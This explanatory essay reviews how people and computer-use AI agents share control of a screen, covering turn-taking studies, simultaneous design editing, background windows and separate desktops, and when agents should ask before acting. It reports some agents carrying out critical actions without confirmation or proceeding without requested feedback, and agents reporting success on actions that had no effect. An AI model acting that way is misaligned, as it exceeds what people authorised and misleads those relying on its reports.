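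When the Mac is unlocked, Codex may need control of only one application. OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* warns that Codex takes control of the application it is operating, and suggests giving it one browser while the person uses another. It also advises against running two tasks in the same application, because Codex then has trouble keeping track of the window. This division isn't available on Windows. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026) reported that Codex runs on the active desktop there and can't work in the background while the person continues in the same session.

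### A test of taking turns

Product documentation explains the rules but not how well they work. The most direct test of taking turns is *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Chrome extension in which a person and an agent alternate on the same web page. It is older than most of these products.

The agent suggests its next action, highlighting the element it would use and explaining why. If the person does nothing for five seconds, the extension carries out the action. The person can instead reject or pause it, work on the page themselves, and press "resume" whenever they like. While the person is acting, the extension records what they click and type. A language model turns this record into a short list of actions, merging keystrokes into one entry and dropping stray scrolling. The list is added to the agent's history, so the agent doesn't have to infer the person's changes from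 the page.

The extension starts recording only after the person rejects or pauses an action. If someone corrected the arrival date without pressing anything, the agent could see the new date, but its history would not show that the person had entered it. The five seconds also lengthen the time between the agent's observation and its action.

Huq and colleagues tested the system on 27 tasks across five sites, including shopping, social and technical ones, from WebArena, a benchmark with its own copies of common types of website. Three of the researchers acted as users. The team compared a person working with the agent, the agent working alone, and a person working alone. They tested the agent with both a large model (GPT-4o) and a small one (Llama 3.1 8B).

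| Condition | Tasks solved | Person's steps per task | Agent's steps per task | Tasks the agent itself completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.48 | 48% |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 1.14 | 6.36 | 52% |
| Llama alone | 4% | 0 | 7.00 | 4% |
| Llama with a person | 81% | 4.15 | 4.77 | 5% |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.93 | 0 | – |

With GPT-4o, the person took only 15.2% of the steps, and the pair solved about twice as many tasks as the agent did alone. People stepped in an average of 0.73 times per task, typically when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or made an obvious mistake, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order. This is good evidence that a few well-timed takeovers can substantially improve a mediocre agent's results.

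The comparison with people working alone is much weaker. On 27 tasks, the difference between 95% and 89% is fewer than two tasks. The users had also designed the system, and Huq and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the conditions may have affected the results. With Llama, the person and the agent together solved fewer tasks than the person did alone, although the person took less than half as many steps as when working alone.

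The share of steps also understates the person's effort, because they had to watch every suggestion in case it was wrong. At up to five seconds each, 6.36 agent steps mean as much as 32 seconds of waiting per task. Huq and colleagues counted steps but did not report time, so the system could have reduced clicks without saving time. They recognise that constant observation is a burden and hope to limit it to critical steps.

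The last column counts the successful tasks in which the agent took the final step. GPT-4o did so in 48% of tasks alone and 52% with a person's help, a difference of about one task, so nearly all of the improvement came from tasks that the person finished. The agent may have done most of the work on those tasks and left the person a trivial final step. Still, the study is much clearer evidence for the value of takeover than for the value of handback.

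GPT-4o is also an old model. Current agents would probably solve many of these tasks alone, leaving fewer for the person to rescue. But these agents might also make mistakes that are harder to notice in five seconds. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

### Getting control back to the agent

People may forget to hand control back. They correct the date, see a complete form and turn to something else while the agent waits. A reminder would at worst annoy them, so it is safer than returning control automatically after, say, thirty seconds without input, as in the shared applications that passed the floor after a pause in typing. Someone reading the cancellation terms isn't typing, so a timer could let the agent book the room while they are still deciding.

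The same problem arises when the agent asks a question and gets no answer. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent, now withdrawn, could ask for feedback but sometimes moved ahead without it. CowPilot's five-second rule also treats silence as consent. That may be fine for scrolling or opening a menu, where a mistake does little harm, but a person who looks away for five seconds should not return to find that the agent has paid for a booking. A system could let harmless actions go ahead by default and require a clear "yes" for the rest.

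Sometimes the transfer of control fails. OpenAI said that after a takeover, ChatGPT agent would try to continue from its earlier state but might have to set up the run again or ask the person a second time. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the cloud browser asked the tester to take over, but the tester couldn't because the interface had frozen. This weakness is inherent in exclusive control, because when a transfer breaks down, the party that should act can't and the other isn't allowed to. Claude Code handles one version of this problem by releasing its lock if the session holding it crashes. For the person, the equivalent would be a stop button that works even when the agent or its page doesn't respond.

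Successful transfers also take time, though often not much. After a handback, the agent has to look at the screen again and make a new decision, which took an average of 6.5 seconds in Xu's measurements. If people stepped in as often as they did in CowPilot with GPT-4o, this would add about five seconds per task, plus the time to press "Resume". That short delay is worthwhile if it prevents a booking on the wrong date. Handbacks would be much more disruptive for a designer who moves a shape on a shared canvas every few seconds, because the agent would spend most of the session stopping and restarting.

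## The case for working at the same time

A system can let the designer and the agent work on a shared canvas at the same time, so the agent doesn't have to stop for every small edit. The agent keeps track of what the designer changes. The designer can then fix the spacing of a heading while the agent lays out the next part of the page.

Working at the same time saves time, and it also lets people adjust their instructions as the work proceeds. People often find out what they want by watching the work take shape, so they can't state every preference at the start. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes an agent system for complex work, argues that research tasks are "better specified by execution" and that if the user can clarify the plan only beforehand, the agent is tied to an outdated reading of the request.

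Showing an agent what you want is also often easier than explaining it. Dragging a logo closer to a title takes a second, while describing the right distance can take several sentences and still fail. A person could make the same change during a takeover, but they would have to stop the agent first. If every small improvement requires stopping and restarting the agent, people may decide that most of them aren't worth making.

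Whether this outweighs the clarity of taking turns depends on how often people have such improvements to make and how well the agent handles them. *LACE* (2025), which presents an image-making system that supports both turn-taking and parallel work, cites a review of 92 creativity tools in which 89.1% let the person and the system work in parallel. The popularity of this design among developers doesn't show that it worked better.

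### When the agent can't tell whose edit it was

The most detailed evidence comes from the two studies by Son and colleagues, a team based mainly at KAIST in South Korea. In the first, ten professional designers each spent 15 minutes on one section of a webpage and 25 minutes on a whole page. They spoke to the agent and selected objects on the canvas to show what they meant by "this". The agent handled each request in up to ten cycles. In each cycle it chose commands from a set of 38 in Figma, such as creating a rectangle, and ran them. A small character on the canvas showed where it was working.

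All ten designers said this felt like working with the agent, not like handing over a job and reviewing the result. They could guess its next steps and often saw early that it had misunderstood them or that their instruction had been vague. "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening," one said. Another saw the direction the agent was taking and started collecting reference images for the next section. Eight said that watching made them more aware of how they wanted things done, which made them want to join in.

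But this agent couldn't tell the designers' edits from its own, and designers whose edits it undid or misread stopped intervening. That flaw was probably not the only reason designers held back, since six said that earlier experience with other agents had already made them reluctant to interrupt. Son and colleagues don't report how many edits the agent reverted, so it's unclear how common the problem was.

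### How CLEO keeps track of the person's edits

For the second study, the team built a new agent, CLEO, that tries to separate the designer's changes from its own:

1. When the designer makes a request, CLEO compares the canvas with the version from the end of its last run. It was idle in between, so it attributes every difference to the designer.
2. The model chooses a set of Figma commands and runs them. The designer can keep editing in the meantime.
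3. A language model compares the earlier canvas, the results the commands reported, and the canvas as it is now. If a command made a button blue and the button is now green, the designer presumably changed it. The model writes one summary of the agent's actions and another of the designer's.
4. Another model call reviews the plan. Its instructions are to keep the plan unless the designer's edit clearly conflicts with the overall goal or signals a new direction. Minor fixes and styling changes don't count, but anything the designer has said in the meantime takes priority.
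5. CLEO checks what is left to do. It must not redo what the designer has finished or change what they have altered. If they copied something the agent made, it leaves the copy alone. It then starts the next cycle or stops.

The designer still has priority, because CLEO may not delete, revert or override the designer's edits unless asked to. In effect, the designer controls whatever they touch and the agent controls the rest, so the system divides control by object instead of by time.

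Step 3 is the weak point because CLEO infers who made a change instead of recording it. The model gets detailed information only about the outermost layer of objects, and according to its instructions, changes to objects nested inside these may be harder to detect. Figma can also rearrange objects automatically, which the model might mistake for the designer's work. An edit the designer makes after the agent has chosen its commands doesn't affect the plan until the cycle is over, and CLEO's instructions to do as much as possible in one go lengthen this delay.

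An environment can avoid the guesswork by labelling each action with the role of whoever took it, as the shared workspaces in *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) do. These workspaces also notify both parties when a shared part changes. Labelling is more reliable than comparing pictures of a canvas, but it works only if all input passes through the environment, and it records who made a change but not why.

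### What the designers did while CLEO worked

Twelve professional designers with an average of 4.2 years' experience took part in the second study. On the first day, they spent 30 minutes filling an empty section of a web portfolio and 40 minutes designing a startup's page from scratch. On the second day, they watched clips of their sessions and explained what they had been doing. Son and colleagues analyzed 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request.

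| What the designer did during the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.20% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked at the same time on the design | 33.73% |
| Gave spoken direction or a new task | 26.67% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 200% because a turn could last several cycles, and a designer could watch, adjust something, speak and then turn to other work. Concurrent work occurred in 86 turns. In 45 of these, just over half, the designer also gave spoken direction, and in 54 they left the agent alone for part of the time. The designers intervened in some way in 115 turns, or 45%.

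The 33.73% figure covers five activities. Three were editing the same object as the agent, completing something still on the agent's list, and changing an object to show the agent what to do. In the other two, the designer worked on a copy, either reusing part of the agent's unfinished work or duplicating the whole piece to develop it separately. Son and colleagues don't give separate figures for the five, so the designer and the agent may have worked on the same object in far fewer than a third of turns.

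The interviews revealed six reasons for intervening:

| Reason | Share of turns | What designers did |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the agent's work dropped | 15.29% | Joined in, gave direction or stopped it |
| They thought of a new task for the agent | 15.29% | Gave direction or stopped it |
| They wanted to see or use the result sooner | 14.51% | Joined in |
| The agent had misread the request | 10.59% | Joined in, gave direction or stopped it |
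| The design was ready for fine detail | 9.80% | Joined in |
| The unfinished work gave them a new idea | 4.31% | Joined in |

These numbers only partly support the argument that people discover what they want by watching. Many designers said in the interviews that watching had revealed preferences they hadn't considered. But a new idea from the unfinished work was a reason for joining in during only about 11 of the 255 turns. Designers more often thought of a new task for the agent, but then they spoke to the agent or stopped it, which they could also do if they and the agent took turns working. Wanting results sooner and refining details are better-supported reasons for working at the same time.

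The designers' choices also depended on their situation. They joined in when they had no other work, found the change easier to make than to describe, and expected the result to be good. They gave spoken direction when the change was easy to put into words and they had their own work that was about as important as the agent's or somewhat more important. They stopped the agent when they didn't know how else to intervene or thought it couldn't do the task. Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do tended to keep watching, even when they saw a reason to step in.

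So people worked alongside the agent mainly when they had attention to spare. Four designers said they had left a problem alone because they were busy and correcting the agent felt like a burden. Working at the same time may improve a design, but the designer still has to supervise the agent.

### One edit, three readings

An agent can know who made an edit and still not know what to do about it. Suppose an agent is building a page with profile cards for three of a company's employees. It has finished the first card, which has square corners, and is about to make the second. The designer copies the first card, rounds the corners of the copy and types in another employee's name.

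The designer may be correcting the style, in which case the agent should round the corners of the first card and make the others match. They may be trying something out for another page, in which case the agent should ignore the copy and make two more cards with square corners. Or the copy may be the second card, so the agent only has to make the third. The designer may also want both to supply the second card and to change the style of all three.

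A wrong guess produces a visibly wrong page. If the designer meant the copy as the second card and the agent treats it as separate work, the page has four cards. If the designer was only experimenting and the agent takes the edit as a correction, it applies a style the designer hadn't decided on. The copy's position could help the agent guess, because a card placed in the row beside the first is more likely to be part of the page than one placed far outside it.

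Son and colleagues recommend that future agents use this kind of context. CLEO's rules are cruder. They protect the copy under all three readings and have the agent skip work the designer has already done. But they don't treat a styling change as a reason to revise the plan, so CLEO may not apply the rounded corners to the other cards. The study doesn't report how often CLEO interpreted edits correctly.

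*CoWriter* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing agent that can edit a document at the same time as a person. If the person renames someone in one place, the agent changes the name everywhere else. This saves work if the name was wrong throughout, but it spreads an error if the person changed it because that one sentence was about somebody else. In a study with 14 graduate students, participants felt more ownership of texts they wrote with this system than with a plainer assistant. Both versions allowed simultaneous editing, so something else must explain the difference, such as the agent's guidance through the stages of writing.

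People can use words to clarify an edit. A designer who rounds one corner and says "all of them, please" has removed most of the ambiguity. This may be one reason people so often edited and spoke in the same turn. *Apodex 1.1* relies on messages alone. If a message changes only the method or the priorities, the agent updates the affected parts of its plan. If it materially changes the goal, the agent starts a new task and keeps any earlier work that is still valid.

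The agent can also show how it has understood the edit. *Plover* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, found that people struggled to understand what the agent was about to do, and recommends that agents replan explicitly rather than adapt silently. CLEO revises its plan internally and shows a message of fewer than ten words after each cycle, mostly about what it has just done, so the designer might not find out how CLEO understood the copied card until it makes the next card.

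In the hotel booking, an agent with CLEO's rules would recognise the 15th as the person's correction and wouldn't change it back to the 14th. The more serious problem is that it would still continue with its plan and press "Book", because a new date doesn't conflict with the goal of booking a room. Continuing by default is sensible on a canvas, where a wrong guess can usually be undone. On a booking form, a wrong guess could cost the person the price of a night's stay, so the agent should ask before the last step, even if it correctly tracks who made each edit.

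### Would taking turns have worked as well?

Son and colleagues didn't compare CLEO with a version that took turns, so the KAIST studies can't answer this question. The difference between their two studies isn't a clean test of attribution either, because the second had different participants and tasks, and CLEO also let designers stop the agent or speak to it during a run. The participants were experts in the kind of work they were doing, and each used CLEO on only one day.

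The setting was also unusually favourable. CLEO changed the design through Figma commands and took its instructions by voice, so it avoided the conflicts over the pointer and keyboard focus that occur when an agent clicks and types on a shared desktop. Figma also lets several people edit one file at once, whereas a hotel's booking form is designed for one customer at a time. An agent that works through the screen would have to solve these problems before it could interpret the person's edits.

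Shao and colleagues compared an agent working with a person to an agent working alone. In their main study, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent on travel plans, data analysis or a review of related research, in 150 sessions. The person and the agent could both act at any time, and the agent could also send a message or wait. People preferred the joint result to the lone agent's in 86% of comparisons for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research reviews. This is evidence for involving people, but not for having them work at the same time as the agent, because the agent working alone received only the initial request.

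Between 21% and 32% of people's actions in the study were in the workspace, and the rest were mainly messages. This suggests that people valued being able to act directly, although some of the workspace actions were private searches, which couldn't conflict with the agent's work. The agents also had trouble judging what they were allowed to do, and in 18% of sessions the agent carried out a critical action without getting confirmation first. Newer models may do better, but free access to a workspace doesn't give an agent good judgment about when to use it.

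In the direct comparison, 20 professionals tried both turn-taking and free interaction in each of two tasks. Average satisfaction was higher with free interaction, rising from 3.55 to 3.95 out of 5 for travel planning and from 3.55 to 4.25 for data analysis. In each task, 70% of participants preferred it. That makes 28 of 40 preferences, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, every participant took turns first, so practice with the agent could account for some of the improvement.

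The turn-taking version was also a weak comparison, because the person and the agent had to alternate and an overlay blocked the person's input during the agent's turn. The one-controller design described earlier would let the person take control at any time. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike waiting for an agent they can't interrupt, but not whether they would prefer working simultaneously to a system that lets them take over immediately. Shao and colleagues don't recommend free interaction for every task. They expect it to help most when people share a workspace they can manipulate and want to shape the result directly.

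Some of the benefits don't require working at the same time. In *Cassette-Editor*, the person and the agent take turns, and their edits appear in one history. Once the agent's run is over, the person can revise or undo what it did. This makes correction easy without requiring the agent to interpret edits mid-run, but the person can't steer the work by hand while the agent is working.

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) studied the simpler choice of whether to do a task or give it to an agent. They had 73 students complete 16 small tasks on a website for managing posts and users. One group used only the ordinary interface, one could also use a chat agent, and one was told to use the agent as much as possible. Those told to use the agent averaged 5.71 clicks per task, compared with 8.05 for those with a free choice and 9.99 for those without an agent. But their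 average time of 46.6 seconds wasn't significantly shorter than the 51.9 seconds for those with a free choice or the 48.2 seconds for those without an agent.

How much people used the agent varied more between individuals than between tasks, with individual differences accounting for about half the variation. Some participants hardly used the agent even when told to rely on it. This supports giving people both options, because no single division of work suited everyone. The finding is weak evidence about sharing control during a task, since participants weren't correcting an agent while it worked, and Dizon and colleagues didn't test controls for taking over.

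After many successful actions, the website in their system automatically opened the page where the change appeared, so that the participant could check it. This helps someone who is waiting for the result, but it would take someone who is filling in another page away from that page.

The students were also no more reluctant to use the agent for risky actions. They sent it an average of 0.386 messages per deletion task and 0.250 per update task, and the differences between task types weren't statistically significant. Message counts are a rough measure, and people may have worded their requests more carefully when deleting something. Even so, a system that lets both the person and the agent do anything shouldn't depend on people doing the dangerous steps themselves. Dizon and colleagues recommend putting the safeguards on the agent's side, with previews, confirmations and reversible actions.

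## The case for giving the agent its own window or machine

The person and the agent can also avoid interfering with each other by working in separate places. If the agent has its own pointer, input focus and window, the person can't disrupt it by bumping the mouse while it drags a file, and their typing can't end up in the agent's form. The agent doesn't have to guess whether a click was a quick correction or an attempt to take over, because the person's clicks never reach its window. They don't need to settle who is in control until the person chooses to step in.

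Most of the collisions described earlier happen because a desktop has one pointer and one keyboard, which serve one focused window. Desktops had this limit long before agents. Bonacci (2026), in *Inside macOS window internals*, blames it for the failure of many agent products since 2024. His company, Cua, makes tools for computer-use agents. It used to recommend virtual machines and did not encourage customers to run agents on their own desktops.

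### The move to background computer use

OpenAI brought this arrangement to ordinary Mac applications on 16 April 2026. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced background computer use, in which Codex clicks and types with its own cursor. OpenAI says several agents can run at once without interfering with the person's work "in other apps", but it makes no such promise about the app Codex is using.

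MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* (2026) describes a day in which the reviewer dealt with email while Codex read Slack channels, a social media timeline and a feed reader, then wrote a report on all three. Another task, installing and testing shortcuts, was still running after six hours. Few people would give up their computer to an agent for that long, so being able to keep using it is a large part of the appeal. However, one enthusiastic review can't establish how often things go wrong.

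Claude had no equivalent in April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI drastically updates Codex desktop app to use all other apps*. *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Claude gained one in early September. Anthropic now makes background work the default on macOS 15 and later.

Windows users have had less choice. The Tech Outlook reported that Codex's computer use arrived on Windows in late May without the background option, and Anthropic describes background windows only for the Mac. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026) suggests running Codex inside a virtual machine or following the task from a phone. Using a phone lets the person supervise from elsewhere but doesn't free the computer for other work.

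### How a click reaches a window that isn't in front

The usual way to simulate a click on a Mac adds it to the same stream as the physical mouse's input, so the visible pointer jumps to the spot. An agent working in the background needs another method, and Bonacci describes the one his team built into cua-driver, an open-source program that any agent can use to operate Mac apps. This is the developers' account of their own product, which they wrote after seeing Codex, and Codex may work differently.

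Where possible, the driver uses the accessibility interface to press an application's buttons without clicking, which works even when another window covers them. Drawing canvases and some web content don't support this, so the driver sends a click to one chosen process instead of to the whole desktop.

Chrome ignores many clicks of this kind because they lack details a real mouse would supply. Bonacci's team got around this by sending them through SkyLight, an undocumented Apple component, after a decoy click outside every window. Many applications also ignore input unless their window is active. macOS normally brings a window to the front when activating it, but the driver activates the window without bringing it to the front. Keystrokes were easier because the driver can send them to one process only.

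Bridge, which develops another agent, disputes parts of this account in *macOS can support two cursors at the same time*. It found that an ordinary Apple function could deliver the clicks without SkyLight, and that activating windows through SkyLight was unstable. Bridge's method clicks in the middle of the target window while blocking the messages that would take the focus away from the person's app. This relies on the first click in an inactive window usually only activating that window. In an application where the first click does more, the agent could accidentally press whatever is in the middle of the window.

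Bridge acknowledges that its approach may depend on macOS bugs and that some techniques fail in some apps. Both teams worked out their methods largely by experiment, so an Apple update could break either team's methods.

None of this requires a second visible cursor, which Bridge dismisses as "visual theater". Bonacci (2026), in *Inside Windows computer-use*, explains that the Windows version of cua-driver paints the agent's cursor in a transparent layer and sends the agent's actions by a separate route. The painted cursor shows anyone watching where the agent is about to act, but the agent would work the same without it. Adding one to an agent that sends ordinary mouse events would not stop the person and the agent from competing for the real pointer.

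### When the agent has to come to the front

Background methods don't work everywhere. Cua has the driver try them in this order:

1. It operates a button or field through the accessibility interface.
2. It clicks or types at a position in the window's screenshot, still in the background.
3. In a browser tab, it acts on the page's structure.
4. If nothing else works, it brings the window to the front, sends the input and then restores the person's app.

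The last step briefly interrupts the person. Games and canvas apps such as Blender need it. On Windows, some clicks in Chrome and some drags need it too. There the driver refuses by default, so the agent can't take the person's focus without requesting the foreground for that one action. The rule is sensible, but the request goes to the agent's software, and the person may never know about it.

Background input can also fail unnoticed. Cua warns that an application may receive an event without making the change, and that the driver can verify only actions it takes through the accessibility interface. After any other action, the agent has to look at the window again to see whether it worked. The bare "OK" in the booking form has the same weakness, but with background input there may be nobody watching the window.

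Anthropic's exceptions for Claude resemble Cua's last step, although Anthropic doesn't explain its method. It says Claude "generally waits" while the person is typing. Claude would have no obvious reason to wait if it never needed the person's input focus, and Gangwar takes the sentence to mean that Claude waits before taking over the keyboard. The word "generally" means Claude may not always wait. Anthropic mentions only typing, so someone dragging a file can't count on Claude to wait.

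Claude also asks for permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will ask again. Someone who agrees could lose the screen again an hour later, when they have forgotten about it. Anyone who chooses "Full control" in the settings gives up the separation entirely.

Even an agent that stays in its own window can affect other windows. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email app, which might open in Chrome even if the person never allowed Claude to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

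The person can break the separation too, by clicking in the app that the agent is using. OpenWork, which makes another agent for the Mac, pauses the agent when this happens. If the agent is working through an app's own controls, any input from the person in that app pauses it, and only the person can resume. If the agent is using the mouse and keyboard, any input from the person pauses it, and so does switching to another app. Both can therefore work at once only while the agent uses an app's own controls and the person stays in a different app.

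### Separate desktops and machines

An agent with its own desktop doesn't need the last step on Cua's list, because it can bring any window to the front there without disturbing the person's desktop.

*UFO2* (2025), a research system for Windows, gives the agent its own desktop by having the computer connect to itself through Remote Desktop, Microsoft's tool for using a computer from a distance. This desktop appears in a window that the person can move or minimise. Older office automation software, which repeats scripted steps such as copying invoices into an accounting program, has a similar option. UiPath, one of the main suppliers, calls its version Picture-in-Picture.

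Microsoft has been building the idea into Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced an "agent workspace" with its own desktop, and a separate Windows account for the agent. A month later, *Copilot on Windows* (2025) offered testers an agent that sorts photos and converts files in that workspace. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes the workspace as still in preview and more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations.

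The agent's separate account also lets Windows set permissions for the agent alone and, in principle, record whether the agent's account or the person's changed a file. Windows can't do either when the agent works in the person's account. But if the agent signs in to the hotel's site with the person's password, the site still treats them as the same customer.

A virtual machine or a remote browser separates the two further. The table compares what each arrangement typically leaves in common.

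| Where the agent works | Own pointer and focus | What the two still share |
|---|---|---|
| Background windows | Most of the time | Screen, clipboard, files, apps and logged-in accounts |
| Second desktop under the person's account, as in *UFO2* | Yes | Files, credentials, settings and network |
| Second desktop under the agent's account, as in Microsoft's preview | Yes | The computer and several personal folders |
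| Virtual machine | Yes | Any folders, clipboard or accounts the person connects |
| Remote browser | Yes | Any online accounts the person signs in to |

The setups in the lower rows look safer, but they give the agent less to work with. Codex could summarise the reviewer's Slack channels because the reviewer was already signed in. In a new virtual machine, someone would first have to install Slack and log in. *UFO2* passes the person's credentials and settings to the second desktop so that applications behave the same in both. Most people want an agent to work on their own files and accounts, but the more of these a designer connects, the more the person and the agent can still interfere with each other.

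### What they still share

Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reports that agents in Microsoft's workspace can read from and write to folders such as Desktop, Downloads and Pictures. If the agent is sorting Downloads while the person is looking for a file there, it may move the file before the person finds it. If both open the same text file in ordinary editors, whoever saves last may overwrite the other's work.

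Programmers have a better way to handle conflicting edits. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises people not to let two tasks modify the same files, but it also describes cloud tasks that work on a separate copy of the project. When someone later combines the copies, the version control software flags places where both sides changed the same lines. Someone still has to resolve the conflict, but nobody's work disappears in the meantime. Few other kinds of work have a tool like this.

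On a Mac, an agent that works in background windows also shares the person's clipboard. OpenAI lists the clipboard among the things Codex can interact with. The agent could therefore paste something the person had just copied. Background work could make this mistake more common, because the person can keep copying and pasting while the agent works. An agent can often avoid it by entering text directly into a field instead of pasting. A virtual machine prevents it only if the person leaves clipboard sharing off.

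Accounts are harder to separate. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a choice between ChatGPT's built-in browser and the person's regular Chrome, where the agent can use sites they have already signed in to. The built-in browser keeps its own browser state, so signing out there doesn't necessarily sign the person out of Chrome. But once both browsers are signed in to the same shop account, they usually share a basket. If the person adds a coat while still deciding whether to buy it, the agent might buy it along with the batteries it was sent to order. Giving the agent a separate computer wouldn't help, because the shop keeps the basket on its server.

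Opening one document in two windows can cause similar trouble. Online editors merge changes from several people as they type, but Jiang and colleagues' Google Sheets test showed that an agent may not take those changes into account.

### One booking, two windows

Suppose the person has already booked the hotel room for 14 May without breakfast. They ask the agent to add breakfast, and it opens the booking in a background window. Meanwhile, the person notices that the date should be 15 May and corrects it in their own browser.

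| Time | Agent's window | Person's window | Booking on the hotel's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Opens the form, which shows 14 May and no breakfast | Other work | 14 May, no breakfast |
| 10:00:20 | Looks for the breakfast option | Changes the date to 15 May and saves | 15 May, no breakfast |
| 10:00:40 | Ticks "breakfast" and saves | Still shows 15 May | 14 May, with breakfast |

When the agent saved its form, it overwrote the person's corrected date with the old one, because many forms send every field when saved, including unchanged ones. Database designers call this a lost update. It happened without any unexpected pointer movement or change of focus, and both the person and the agent did what they meant to do. The person may not find out until they arrive at the hotel, because their own window still shows the right date.

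The last-moment checks described earlier probably wouldn't have caught this. They detect changes on the agent's screen, but here only the record behind the page changed. Another screenshot would still show 14 May unless the agent reloaded the page or the site updated it automatically.

The hotel's developers could prevent the error with version numbers. If the booking is at version 7 when both windows open it, the person's save makes it version 8. The site then rejects the agent's change because it is based on version 7, so the agent has to reload the form, which now shows the 15th, and add breakfast there. The site could instead save only the fields each party changed. That would work here, but if the person had reduced the booking from two guests to one while the agent was ordering two breakfasts, the booking would end up with one guest and two breakfasts.

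An agent's developers can't add version numbers to somebody else's website, but they can have the agent reload the form shortly before changing it and check the whole booking after saving. Reloading shortens the period in which the person's change can be lost. Checking the booking afterward might reveal an unexpected date, but only if the agent noticed the 15th when it reloaded.

These conflicts should still be much rarer than collisions on a shared screen. Say the agent takes eight actions between opening the form and saving it, at about 6.5 seconds each. The booking is then exposed for 52 seconds. If the person changes that booking at random once an hour, the chance of a change in that time is

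1 − exp(−52 / 3,600) ≈ 1.4%

This rate is invented, like the six focus changes a minute assumed earlier, and people are more likely to edit a booking when they have just been thinking about it. Even so, someone using their computer constantly clicks in other windows and seldom opens the record their agent is editing. Separation therefore replaces frequent collisions, many harmless and easy to notice, with occasional ones that can stay hidden for weeks.

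### Less interference, less to see

The person also sees less of the agent's work. People who watch the agent can catch a misunderstanding early, as the designers in Son and colleagues' first study did. When the agent works behind other windows, they usually learn about it from the result. Bonacci, describing an agent that repairs and tests software while he types in another window, writes, "I find out the fix worked because the agent tells me." Relying on the agent's report is convenient when the agent is right, but the agent may be basing that report on input that had no effect.

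A second cursor doesn't help here, since it is visible only while the agent's window is. *UFO2*'s movable window is more useful, as long as the person doesn't minimise it. OpenWork's *Use desktop apps* describes a view that shows the agent's window and its activity next to three buttons: "Take over", which pauses the agent's input, "Continue", which hands control back, and "Stop". The person can watch the agent and step in when necessary. Once they step in, they are back in a shared session and need the same clear takeover and handback as in any other.

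The developers' tests don't show whether this trade is worthwhile. Cua counts a background action as a success only if the application really changed and the person's focus, pointer and front window stayed as they were. This is a strict test of interference, but it doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes people miss.

Whether a person can leave an agent to work unattended in its own window probably depends on whether they can correct the result afterwards. If the agent summarises the wrong Slack channel, the person loses a few minutes and can ask again, but if it books a room for the wrong night, they may lose what they paid for it. OpenAI tells users to stay present for payments and for changes to account or security settings. A background window leaves the person's pointer free during those tasks, but they still have to watch the agent.

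## The case for an agent that knows when to yield

Someone who leaves an agent working in another window needs it to get their attention at the right moment. If the agent asks about everything, they might as well do the task themselves, but if it never asks, they may not learn about a wrong hotel date until too late. The right amount of asking depends on the person. Some people want to approve each step and others only want the result, so any fixed rule will suit some of them badly. The students in Dizon and colleagues' study, for instance, varied widely in how much they used an agent.

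An agent could instead learn when a particular person tends to step in, offer them control just before that point, and otherwise carry on. If this worked well, people wouldn't have to constantly answer the agent's questions or watch what it does. Designers could combine it with any of the other three answers, because an agent with its own window or a strict turn-taking rule still has to decide when to call for the person.

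### Acting, asking or waiting

The idea is much older than today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, described LookOut, a program that read a person's email and could schedule meetings from it. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software can start an action. LookOut estimated how likely the person was to want its help, then went ahead if the probability was high, asked if it was in between, and did nothing if it was low.

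Horvitz derived the cut-off points from how good or bad each outcome would be. The hotel booking shows how this works, with costs invented for the purpose. Suppose the agent is about to press "Book", and p is the probability that the person is ready for it to do so. Booking too early costs 100 points, holding back when the person is ready costs 10, and a question costs 2 whatever the answer. The expected costs are:

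- book now: 100 × (1 − p)
- ask: 2
- wait: 10 × p

To keep the expected penalty lowest, the agent should wait when p is below 20%, book when p is above 98%, and ask when p is in between. For someone who hates interruptions, the penalty for a question might be 8 points. The agent should then wait until p reaches 80%, ask between 80% and 92%, and book above that. If the next action is only to scroll down, and the penalty for scrolling at the wrong moment is 1 point, the agent should never ask, because the penalty for a question is larger than the penalty for the mistake.

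The best moment to yield therefore depends on the person and the action. It can also depend on whether the person is still reading, so Horvitz had LookOut wait longer to offer help when a message was long.

The arithmetic is easy once the agent knows p, but when a person corrects a date on a form, the agent learns little about whether they are ready to book. Researchers have recently tried to estimate something close to p from records of when people step in.

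### Four ways of supervising an agent

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* presents CowCorpus, a record of 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. Each person did ten standard tasks and ten of their own choosing, such as shopping, planning or looking up information. They used the CowPilot extension with GPT-4o as the model. The corpus contains more than 4,200 actions by people and agents.

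Some of the reasons people gave for intervening are easier for an agent to anticipate than others. An agent that keeps repeating itself could detect the repetition in its own history and ask for help. When it clicks the wrong element, it usually doesn't detect the mistake. It can't know an unstated preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, but it may be able to detect that there are several brands and that nobody has chosen one.

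The researchers sorted the participants into four groups. People in the hands-off group never intervened. Those in the hands-on group watched closely and stepped in fairly often. Collaborators shared the work with the agent. People in the takeover group intervened less often than the hands-on group but tended to take over the task when they did.

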